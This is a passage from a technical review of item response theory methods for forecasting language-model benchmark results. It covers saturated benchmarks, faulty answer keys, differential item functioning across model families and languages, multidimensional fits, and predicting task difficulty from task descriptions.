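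Many analysts drop such items or limit how extreme their parameters can be. Land and Bikel did both in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). They removed 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. They also kept every difficulty between −2 and 2 to stop the fit from drifting to extreme values. These choices are sensible for finding faulty items, which was the paper's purpose. In a forecast, capping difficulty at 2 would mean assuming that a model of ability 5 has at least a 95% chance of solving each item with a discrimination of 1 and no upper limit below 1 on the probability of success.

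### Curves that agree until they matter

So far the example has assumed that the curve is logistic. The cumulative normal curve is an equally traditional choice, and with the log-odds divided by 1.7 as its input, it never differs from the logistic by more than about one percentage point. The table compares the two curves for a model whose ability is a given number of logits (units of log-odds) below the item's difficulty.

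| Distance below the difficulty | Success under the logistic curve | Success under the normal curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 11.9% | 12.0% | 1.0 |
| 4 logits | 1.8% | 0.93% | 1.9 |
| 6 logits | 0.25% | 0.021% | 12 |

When a model's ability is six logits below an item's difficulty, the success probabilities from the two curves differ more than tenfold, but an analyst could not tell from any realistic response table which is right. Forty models at that distance would produce an average of 0.1 successes under the logistic curve and 0.008 under the normal one, so the analyst would almost certainly see none in either case.

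The curves are symmetric, so they differ just as much in the failure rates they predict for easy items. A model six logits above an item fails it once in about 400 attempts under the logistic curve and once in about 4,800 under the normal one. The choice of curve, which analysts often make for convenience, therefore makes a large difference to estimates of how often a strong model will fail a routine task.

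Real curves may not be symmetric. Lee and Jo review earlier work that links asymmetry to an item's complexity, such as the number of steps in its solution. Suppose a model must get all five steps of a task right, and its chance on each step is σ(x), where x is its ability minus the difficulty of a step. Its chance on the whole task is σ(x)^5, which is 0.03 at x = 0 and 0.21 at x = 1. A 2PL curve through those two points predicts a chance of 0.95 at x = 3, but the true chance is 0.78. The curve looks steep for weak models because they are likely to fail several steps, so small gains in ability help them a lot, and it flattens for strong models because when they fail, they usually miss only one step.

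Lee and Jo handle such cases by allowing several unobserved reasons for a right or wrong answer. Their curve behaves like a 2PL at each ability, but its discrimination and difficulty change along the scale. They also warn that fitted parameters don't always measure what their names suggest. For example, apparent guessing in a three-parameter fit may really be asymmetry in the curve. This matters for extrapolation because parameters fitted on weak models may describe the curve only at those models' abilities.

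### Why strong models still fail easy items

The logistic curve rises towards 1, so it implies that a sufficiently able model almost never fails. In practice, such a model may still fail because the answer key is wrong, a software test rejects a correct solution, or the model makes a careless mistake. The four-parameter curve can represent these failures with an upper limit γ below 1. Without this limit, they lower the model's estimated ability or raise the item's estimated difficulty.

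Suppose 3 of the 100 answer keys in the earlier test are wrong, and a model answers every question correctly. It scores 97, and its estimated ability without a prior is about 3.5, whether its true ability is 8 or 80. The wrong keys limit the measured ability of every strong model, so predictions for harder items will be too low.

Technical failures can do the same. Patel and colleagues found that 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at its highest reasoning setting failed, which was enough to push its average score below that of the next setting down. They treat truncated and empty responses as missing rather than wrong, which restores the expected order. The right treatment depends on the forecast. Predicting how often the system will deliver a finished task requires counting these responses as failures.

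If slips happen at random, the curve for every item levels off slightly below 1. A wrong answer key affects only one item, but the success rate on that item can fall towards 0 as models get better, since stronger models are more likely to give the correct answer, which is then marked wrong.

Land and Bikel use this pattern to find faulty items. They collected responses from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 on seven benchmarks, including science and mathematics questions and tests of picking the best of several responses. They first estimated each model's ability from the items on which stronger models generally did better. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted two curves to each item, one that approaches 1 as ability rises and one that approaches 0. They flag an item if the second curve fits better, because stronger models then seem less likely to give the "correct" answer.

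This flagged 874 items, about 5% of those in the fit. To check the flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models on each item. Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabeled by that standard. Of all 874, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The check isn't fully independent, because these judgments come from strong models, whose disagreement with the answer key also triggers a flag. Removing GPT-5.4's responses from the fit left the ranking almost unchanged.

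Some errors came from the rules used to build a benchmark, and others were copied from older datasets without anyone rechecking them. In one flagged item, the answer labeled as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. The share of flagged items ranged from under 1% of the school mathematics questions to 32% of the hardest chat comparisons in RM-Bench, a test for models that rate answers. A single upper limit for all benchmarks would therefore be a poor correction.

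Most items needed no correction. When Land and Bikel estimated the upper limit from the data, it was above 0.999 for 12,357 of 19,164 items. This may help explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw no benefit from adding an upper limit to every item in their safety benchmarks. If only a few items are faulty, the extra parameter is mostly unnecessary for the rest.

An upper limit is also hardest to estimate on the items that matter most for a new frontier model. The estimate depends on source models whose ability is well above the item's difficulty, and a hard item has few of those. If three such models all solve it, the likelihood is 1 for an upper limit of 1 and 0.51 for an upper limit of 0.8, so three successes can barely distinguish a sound item from one that rejects a fifth of correct attempts. Land and Bikel add that a low fitted limit can mean a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question,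 or an item beyond the best models. Among the 100 items their method found most suspicious, its precision fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

The limit also varies by model. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the faulty keys on 78% of the items that Land and Bikel identified as mislabeled, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to the benchmarks, but they can't confirm either. A model that matches faulty keys this often can score above the limit for models that work out the answers themselves.

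### Few source models, or an unusual mix

A small or uneven set of source models can also leave an item's difficulty uncertain in the middle of the scale. If the models form a weak cluster and a strong cluster, and an item is solved by every strong model and no weak one, its difficulty could lie anywhere in the gap between the clusters. A new model in that gap could then get almost any prediction.

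Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied such problems in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and generated artificial responses from three common kinds of item curve. Because the true parameters are known in a simulation, they could compare the estimated model rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics with the correct values.

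The study compared four ways of fitting the curves. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the unknown abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters. Variational inference replaces those draws with a faster approximation. The fourth method, a pseudo-Siamese estimator, is a neural network.

Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that do scale can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few source models or when their abilities aren't normally distributed. These conditions often occur together in AI evaluation, where a table may hold 50 models that are skewed towards one end of the ability range or come from a few families.

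The predicted probability of success on a single item is calculated directly from its fitted parameters, so it is unreliable if the item's estimated difficulty or discrimination is unreliable. A predicted total score is less affected because errors in different items can cancel. Jiang and colleagues generated their data from item response curves, so their results don't reflect errors caused by wrong answer keys, asymmetric curves or several kinds of ability, and predictions from real data may well be less accurate.

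### How many benchmarks have saturated

These problems are common because many benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group.

Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error to get a ratio R:

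R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when the gap is large compared with the noise. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high, and at least 0.9 as very high. The standard error normally depends on the number of items, n, but this index uses √n instead so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison.

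Replacing n with √n changes the index a lot. Suppose the top score on a 500-item benchmark is 95% and the fifth is 93%. With √n, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points and the index is 0.92, which is very high, while with the actual n, the standard error is 1.5 points and the index is 0.17, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice and found that the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The survey is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating the exact share that are saturated.

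Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 43% of those released within the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend in the saturation index was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did so. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

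The researchers also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score alike but well below the ceiling. The index can be high in either case, but the two pose nearly opposite problems for item curves. On a saturated benchmark, the items are too easy to measure a new model's ability. A stagnant benchmark may have many items that no model has solved, so a new model could have plenty of room to improve, but nobody knows how hard those items are.

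Faulty scoring can also cause a plateau. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions. A stronger model won't fix those items, and a model that begins to pass them may have learned the quirks of the tests.

### Comparing how models solve easy tasks

When all models pass an item, they get the same score even though their work differs. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examines whether transcripts of correctly solved easy tasks can reveal how a model will do on harder ones. A transcript is the record of a model's response, including any visible reasoning and tool use.

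Models from one half-year serve as references for models from the next. An item counts as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. The goal is to predict the new models' ability on the remaining items, measured with 2PL curves that have a fixed guessing floor. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and include GPQA Diamond, several mathematics competitions, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

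The most successful method uses a language model as a judge. The researchers give it a task and two correct transcripts, and it decides which came from the more capable model. They present each pair in both orders, in case the judge is biased towards the first transcript. They then turn its choices into an ability estimate in three steps.

1. If the judge prefers the target model to a reference model in w of n comparisons, the log-odds of a win are roughly ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1)). The added ones keep the result finite when the judge always prefers the same model.
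2. Comparisons between pairs of reference models, whose abilities are known, show how much the log-odds change for each unit of ability. This gives the judge's sensitivity, k.
3. The estimate from one reference model is that model's ability plus the log-odds divided by k. A weighted average combines the estimates from all references and benchmarks, with a prior centred on the average reference model.

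For example, suppose the judge prefers the target in 30 of 40 comparisons with a reference model of ability 1.0. The log-odds are ln(31/11), or about 1.04. If k is 1.5, the estimated ability is 1.0 + 1.04/1.5, or about 1.7.

The main test had 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline gave every target the average ability of the reference models, since passes on saturated items don't distinguish one target from another. The table shows the average squared error in ability.

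| Domain | Baseline | Judge comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, the judges cut the squared error by a factor of about five, reducing the typical error from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. When the researchers accounted for each prediction's uncertainty, the improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Other methods did worse. Asking a judge to rate one transcript at a time and using a numerical summary of the text each gave an error of 1.01, while using simple features such as length gave 0.86.

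The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. The abilities listed for each model allow a rough comparison with a simple trend. Adding the average gain during 2025 to the late-2025 average would have reduced the squared error for the early-2026 targets from 1.15 to about 0.14 in coding, and from 0.23 to about 0.06 in science. These abilities are based on all the items rather than only the unsaturated ones, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the table. They still suggest that a simple trend could have captured much of the improvement, at least in a period of steady progress.

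The transcripts seem to contain information beyond a trend. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the judges' error in coding, cybersecurity and science, and hiding tool use had about the same effect in cybersecurity. That is a problem for predictions about frontier models, because most closed models don't show their reasoning. Even so, when reasoning was hidden for every model, the judges beat the baseline on all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

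Unlike the other methods, the judges showed no clear rise in error as targets moved further above the strongest reference model, but there were too few targets to rule out a moderate rise. Removing the strongest references hurt predictions much more than removing the weakest. Similarly, results from a few strong source models are more informative about an unsolved item than results from many weak ones.

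These judgments can be shallow. In one published example, two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the answer with the longer derivation. That derivation contained a false statement, which the judge missed regardless of which answer came first. A preference for explicit working may track ability in one generation of models but not in the next.

Something similar happened in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared among the targets. In mathematics, the judges had a squared error of 0.24 on the three targets that weren't reasoning models and 6.20 on the five that were. They placed the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On an item with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing floor, an error of that size gives a model with a 50% chance of success a predicted chance of 5% to 11%.

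Removing the unfamiliar reasoning text still left an error of 3.37, so that text was only part of the problem. Across all the half-years tested in science and mathematics, the judges failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten cases. More transcripts didn't reliably help, and they made the predictions worse for mathematics in early 2026. The judges had learned how ability showed in the work of earlier models, but that relationship didn't capture the first reasoning models' large improvement in mathematics.

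## New kinds of model that find different tasks hard

Item curves can also fail for a target model whose ability is well inside the fitted range, even on items that half the source models solve. They rely on the items having the same order of difficulty for the target as for the source models, and different training, tools or languages can change that order.

### Two items and two models

Suppose an algebra item and a history item have Rasch curves with difficulties of −1 and 1. A typical source model of ability 0 has a 0.73 chance of solving the algebra item and a 0.27 chance of solving the history item. A new kind of model has the opposite strengths, with a 0.27 chance on algebra and a 0.73 chance on history. On a benchmark with 500 items of each kind, each model solves about 500 of the 1,000 items, so both get an ability of about 0 and the same predictions. Those predictions are off by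 about 0.46 on every item for the new model.

No single ability estimate fits both subjects. An ability of 2 gives the correct 0.73 for history but raises the algebra prediction to 0.95. An ability of −2 gives the correct 0.27 for algebra but lowers the history prediction to 0.05. The original estimate predicts the correct total of 500, so the benchmark-score error is near zero even though the ECE is 0.46.

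*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* reports a real, even more extreme case. It analyzes 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items whose correct answer is "Yes" and 128 whose correct answer is "No". A model called BgGPT solved every "Yes" item and no "No" item, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores were 49% and 51%, so a single ability fitted to this task would give both models nearly the same chance of solving any given item. The results would be the same if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", so the difference may have little to do with reasoning.

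Two other models in the same data, a small Phi-3 variant and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. On 2,158 items, one model was right and the other was wrong. That count alone is weak evidence that they find different tasks hard, because two models that passed items at random at these rates would disagree on about 2,800. Their scores on individual tasks are better evidence. The Phi model scored 92% on adjective order but only 22% on geometric shapes, while the DeepSeek model scored 56% on both.

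### Differential item functioning

Psychometricians call this problem differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on it. AI models might be grouped by developer, by model family, or by whether they had reasoning training.

One way to test for DIF is to compare residuals. The residual is the actual result minus the predicted probability, so a pass on an item with a predicted 0.7 chance of success gives a residual of 0.3. If an item's residuals are mostly positive in one group of models and mostly negative in another, the item probably favors the first group.

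The Mantel-Haenszel test makes a similar comparison without needing the exact shape of the curve. The analyst sorts the models into bands of similar ability and counts passes and failures in each band. If A and B are the passes and failures in one group, C and D are those in the other, and N is the number of models in the band, the combined odds ratio is

Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

A ratio near 1 means no DIF. If six of eight models in one group pass an item, and one of four models in the same ability band of the other group passes it, the ratio for that band is (6 × 3)/(2 × 1), or 9.

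In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They split the models into three ability bands, averaging about 11 models each. They simulated 5,000 tables without DIF to decide which ratios were too large to be chance, and a handful of items had ratios that large.

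Most of those flags disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models on separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and requests for copyrighted text. The single ability had probably mixed several behaviors, although they don't rule out real differences between the developers. Whatever the cause, a curve based on the single ability would be wrong for these items.

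The other approach is to fit the items separately in each group and compare their difficulties. Each fit has its own zero point, so the analyst needs anchor items, which are assumed to be equally hard in both groups. For their separate fits in each language, Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Among the other items, an average of 48% of the school mathematics problems and 32% of the Global MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively. Over both benchmarks, this amounts to about 22 percentage points in the chance of success for a model that would otherwise have an even chance.

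Estimation error inflates such averages, because even two fits to identical items would give slightly different difficulties. But with about 100 models in each fit, that error would be only about 0.3 logits for an item of medium difficulty. English curves would therefore predict success on the Swahili versions badly for many items, even after correcting for a model's weaker Swahili overall.

Differences between model families seem real but less consistent. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks. After adjusting for several abilities, they measured how much each item still favored each family, separately in two halves of the data that shared no model owners. The correlation between the halves was 0.31 to 0.59, well above chance but too low to correct each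 item reliably.

Zheng and Yang then rescored the models using only the half of the items with the least DIF. This reversed just 3% to 4% of all comparisons between families. But among pairs within one point of each other, it reversed 31% to 47% on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves of the items. They also had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 similar low-DIF items, without telling them which were which. No type of content reliably distinguished the high-DIF items, so reading a task may not reveal which family it favors.

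### Leaving out whole languages and families

The multilingual study of safety guardrails by Zhang, Patel and colleagues tests predictions for groups that are missing from the fit. Its 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models received 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, ten times each. The probability of a safe answer is

P = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

θ is the model's overall safety and δ adjusts it for the language. On the difficulty side, b belongs to the prompt in English, γ to the language as a whole, and τ to the particular prompt in that language. τ is therefore the DIF term. The table shows the AUC of the predictions.

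| Method | Random responses hidden | Whole language hidden | Whole family hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRT with τ | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| IRT without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Other models' rate on the same prompt and language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| The model's own overall rate | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |

With a new family, the curves did worse than looking up how often the other models had answered the same prompt safely. Neither method used any results from the new family, so the comparison is fair. The DIF term still helped for every family, which suggests that models from different developers share many of the shifts between languages. But AUC doesn't measure how well calibrated the probabilities were for a new family.

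The result for a hidden language is less impressive than it looks, because the lookup it is compared with has no data for that language and so falls to 0.5. Each prompt's safety rate in the other nine languages would have been a stronger baseline, but the researchers don't include it.

Some DIF came from faulty translations. The Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car instead asked how to warm one up, and it had one of the largest values of τ. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

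*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) left out one developer's models at a time and predicted their scores on four benchmarks, using up to 95 models. The table gives the average error in percentage points when the model being predicted attempted 64 random items.

| Benchmark | Average score of the other models | Target's own average on the 64 items | Rasch curves |
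|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 13.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 4.9 | 2.0 | 12.8 |

The curves beat the plain average on law, medicine and mathematics, even without data from the target model's family. They failed badly on translation. Going from 16 to 64 items only reduced their error there from 13.3 to 12.8 points, so the main problem was bias rather than chance.

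The poor result on WMT-14 probably comes from how the benchmark is scored, not from the missing family. Each translation gets a BLEU score, which measures its overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 1, whereas Rasch curves are designed for passes and failures. Helm and colleagues' main method, which compares the text of models' answers, had an error of only 1.6 points on translation with the same families left out. The good results on the other three benchmarks are for total scores, not single items.

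### Contamination, reasoning and scaffolds in the residuals

A model that saw some of a benchmark's items in training will do better on those items than its ability suggests. Suppose a model of ability 0 attempts 100 Rasch items of difficulty 0 and has memorized 20 of them. It solves those 20 and about 40 of the other 80, so its estimated ability is 0.41 and its predicted chance of solving each item is 0.6. The average residual is 0.4 on the memorized items and −0.1 on the others. Predictions for new items of the same difficulty will be 10 percentage points too high. If the items varied in difficulty, the largest residuals would be on hard items that were public before the model's training.

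Reasoning training should produce positive residuals on problems that take several steps and negative residuals on items that mainly require recall. Many hard mathematics problems are public, so contamination can produce a similar pattern. Newly written problems help separate the two, because only an advantage from reasoning should persist on them.

A new scaffold should mainly affect the tasks that depend on what changed. Adding web search would help on tasks that require outside information, and a shorter time limit would hurt on long tasks. Splitting an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold doesn't capture these differences, because in a Rasch model a better scaffold then raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task.

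The clearest test is to run the same model on the same items with and without the change. Zhang, Patel and colleagues come close by comparing Grok configurations with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, 35.4% of answers were unsafe in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, 10.0% were unsafe in English and 6.8% in Bengali. The odds of an unsafe answer were therefore about five times lower with reasoning in English and three times lower in Bengali. If only the model's overall ability had changed, the odds would have fallen by more similar factors in the two languages, although averages over many prompts are only a rough guide to how individual items behave.

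Wang and colleagues found a larger contrast between Microsoft's phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The reasoning version's estimated ability was 1.2 logits higher at following constraints and 1.8 higher at resisting pressure to change a correct answer, but 0.4 lower at refusing harmful requests and 0.9 lower at accepting harmless ones. Each category has its own scale, so the sizes of these differences aren't strictly comparable. But because the differences go in opposite directions, a single overall ability would have mispredicted the reasoning version's results. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it is by category rather than by item. The transcript judges that underestimated the first reasoning models had a related problem, because they also relied on patterns from earlier models.

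Even the scoring method can change which items favor a model. In an experiment with 18 models, *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* kept the prompt fixed and switched from scoring each option's text to scoring its letter. Success then depended more on which letter was correct. The models used to fit the curves and the new models therefore need the same scoring method.

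For a single target model, an analyst can look for such patterns only in groups of items. With 50 items in each of two groups, the difference between their average residuals has a standard error of up to 0.1, so only gaps of around 20 percentage points or more would clearly stand out.

### Several abilities, and too few models to estimate them

The obvious remedy is to give each model several abilities and each item a weight for each ability, as some of the earlier studies do. If algebra and history depend on separate abilities, the curves can fit both models in the earlier example exactly.

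The latent space item response model (LSIRM) does something similar with distances. It places models and items on a map and lowers the log-odds of success as the distance between them grows:

P = σ(θ − b − distance)

Two models with the same θ can then have different chances of success on an item because one is closer to it on the map. In a test with 100 of the BBH models, adding a two-dimensional map reduced log loss on hidden responses from 0.354 to 0.332. The comparison model already had separate effects for each combination of task and correct answer, so the improvement was beyond what those effects provided. But the hidden responses were random cells of the response matrix, and a new model would first have to attempt enough items to estimate its position on the map.

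On HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 items, Stewart and colleagues also found that fitting several abilities predicted randomly hidden responses better than fitting one. Log loss was 0.470 for the 2PL with one ability and 0.287 with two, and adding more abilities barely reduced it further. But adding a guessing floor to the one-ability version reduced log loss to 0.322, so much of the apparent need for a second ability may have come from the shape of the curve. They then assigned each item to one of three abilities according to whether it was a direct request, a request in a longer scenario or a copyright request. This fit had a log loss of 0.258 and, because each item needed only one weight, about 40% fewer parameters than the two-ability fit.

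When there are few source models, fitting extra abilities can make predictions much worse. Wang and colleagues fitted several kinds of curve to results from nine reference models in their study of Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for items that a model passes about half the time. They hid a random tenth of the cells in each of four categories. The table gives the total log loss on those cells, and these totals can be compared only within a row.

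| Category | Rasch | 2PL | 3PL | Two abilities | Three abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 7,231 | 7,284 | 6,843 | 13,779 | 14,491 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 6,191 | 6,913 | 6,684 | 10,990 | 18,110 |
| Following constraints | 3,537 | 3,979 | 3,644 | 5,331 | 12,685 |
| Resisting pressure | 7,136 | 7,819 | 7,547 | 10,034 | 12,761 |

In every category, the fits with several abilities looked best on the visible cells, even under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, but were the worst on the hidden cells. A fit with two abilities has to estimate two weights and a difficulty for each item from about eight visible models, and the 40 attempts per model don't make up for having so few models.

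Using two abilities instead of Rasch curves raised log loss by 41% to 91%, and much of that increase came from overconfident predictions. The typical error in the predicted success rate rose only from 0.22–0.26 to 0.27–0.31. Stronger priors might have limited the overconfidence. The comparison uses only one random choice of hidden cells, although the gaps are large and consistent.

With thousands of models to fit, Zheng and Yang chose the number of abilities that best predicted results for models from owners outside the fit. That number ranged from 8 to 128, depending on the benchmark. These outside models each had results on more than a thousand items. Results on only 50 items are not enough to usefully estimate 128 abilities for a new model, however well the item parameters are known.

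Adding ability dimensions to the fit also can't capture a difference that is absent from the source models. If none of them could search the web, their results don't show which items web search would make easier. The first model with web search would have to attempt some of the items itself.

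## Tasks no model has attempted

To predict success on a task that no model has attempted, the analyst learns from attempted tasks which kinds of content tend to be difficult, then estimates the new task's difficulty from its description.

### From a description to a difficulty

Test designers have tried for decades to predict the difficulty of human exam questions from their text, with mixed success. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes an early attempt from 1981, in which Drum and colleagues used surface features of passages, questions and answer options to predict how many students would answer reading questions correctly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) warns that hand-made features may carry over poorly from one subject to another, and *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that predictions from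 the text of medical exam questions have had limited accuracy.

For AI benchmarks, the analyst first fits item response curves as usual, which gives a difficulty b to each task that has responses. The analyst also describes every task with a set of numbers, f. These can be an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar lists for similar texts. They can also be a language model's ratings of the task on a fixed set of questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

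The analyst then fits a regression from the descriptions to the difficulties, usually a ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant w₀ that minimize

Σ (b_j − w·f_j − w₀)² + λ‖w‖²

Without the last term, the penalty on large weights, an embedding of several thousand numbers could reproduce the difficulties of 500 tasks exactly and still predict nothing about the next task. For a new task with description f, the predicted difficulty and the chance of success are

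b̂ = w·f + w₀ and P = σ(θ − b̂)

In a hypothetical example, the regression uses two ratings from 1 to 5, one for specialist knowledge and one for complexity, and gives b̂ = −3 + 0.5 × knowledge + 0.7 × complexity. A task rated 4 for knowledge and 3 for complexity has a predicted difficulty of 1.1, so a model of ability 1.5 has a predicted chance of success of σ(1.5 − 1.1), or about 0.60.

The time a person would need to complete a task may also help predict its difficulty. *Agent psychometrics* cites a 2026 finding by Liu and colleagues that fitted difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time.

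### The first large test on language models

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) brought this approach to language-model benchmarks, using 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. It described each question by a 4,096-number embedding from Llama-3-8B and estimated the regression weights in the same step as the Rasch curves. Adding a question to the bank then requires only its text.

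Across the 22 datasets, difficulties estimated from item text predicted responses about as well as difficulties fitted to each item in the usual way, including on held-out data. Embeddings from a different language model gave similar results.

Truong and colleagues also tried to predict the ability of a new model from the computing power used to train it:

θ = κ₀ + κ₁ ln(training compute)

Training compute was known for 67 models, and the line was fitted on 80% of them. The AUC was 0.82 for models and questions that were both outside the fit, compared with 0.84 for those inside it. The loss is small, but the paper doesn't split the models by strength. It also describes the question difficulties in this test as coming from item fitting, so it's unclear how much evidence the 0.82 gives about prediction from text. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute.

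In a further experiment, Truong and colleagues trained a language model to write entirely new questions of a chosen difficulty. The questions' difficulty was within 0.15 of the target on average, but only according to the team's own difficulty predictor. They then gave 35 models both original and generated questions for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. For the eight models left out of the fitting, ability estimates from the two kinds of question correlated at 0.81. With only eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.25 to 0.96.

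### Coding tasks for agents

*Agent psychometrics* applies the idea to longer tasks, where an agent explores a codebase and runs commands before submitting an answer. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500 per agent, so forecasting results from the tasks' content could save a lot of money. The paper's other three benchmarks are SWE-bench Pro, which has harder software issues from more varied projects; Terminal-Bench 2.0; and GSO, where the agent must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

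The paper describes each task with an embedding of the task and its reference solution, and with 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 gives 12 of the ratings after reading the problem statement, tests and solution, and GPT-5.4 gives the other three after exploring the codebase. A ridge regression then predicts the tasks' Rasch difficulties.

Agents on different leaderboards rarely match, but their parts often do, so *Agent psychometrics* splits ability into one number for the language model and one for the scaffold:

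P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

Adding a language model's ability to a scaffold's ability puts several leaderboards on one scale and gives a prediction for any new pairing of a known model with a known scaffold. On hidden responses, the sum did about as well as most of the alternatives. Using only the larger of the two abilities lowered the AUC from 0.939 to just 0.937, so the experiment offers little evidence that the abilities are additive.

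The table gives the AUC for each type of data left out of the fit. The last column is for the "oracle" fit mentioned earlier, which was also fitted to the hidden responses.

| Left out of the fit | Benchmark | Baseline | Best predictor | Fit on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Random tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Random tasks | GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
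| Random tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| New pairings of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| New pairings of model and scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the predictors close part of the gap to a model fitted on all the data: roughly half on SWE-bench Verified and about a third on the other benchmarks. On a new benchmark, they remain far less accurate than that model, and the paper recommends treating the predicted difficulties as a coarse first estimate.

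The AUC for new tasks probably overstates how well the method predicts which tasks a single agent will solve. The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate on every task, so its AUC within any one agent is 0.5. It reaches 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified only because the test pools agents, and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Part of the predictor's 0.84 must also come from these differences between agents. The paper doesn't report how well the predicted difficulties rank tasks for one agent at a time.

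Much of the accuracy also depends on material that a new task may lack. Ratings based only on the problem statement and the codebase gave an AUC of 0.80 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.71 on GSO, where that was no better than the baseline. Adding the tests and the reference solution raised these to 0.85 and 0.77. A benchmark designer has the tests and a solution, but they aren't available to someone predicting whether next year's model could do a job that nobody has yet done. Truong and colleagues' original method, which uses an embedding of the problem statement alone, got 0.76 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.70 on GSO. Their finding that text does nearly as well as item fitting doesn't extend to these tasks.

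The choice of rater can matter too. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 barely changed the results on SWE-bench Verified or Pro, but on GSO the AUC of the combined predictor fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

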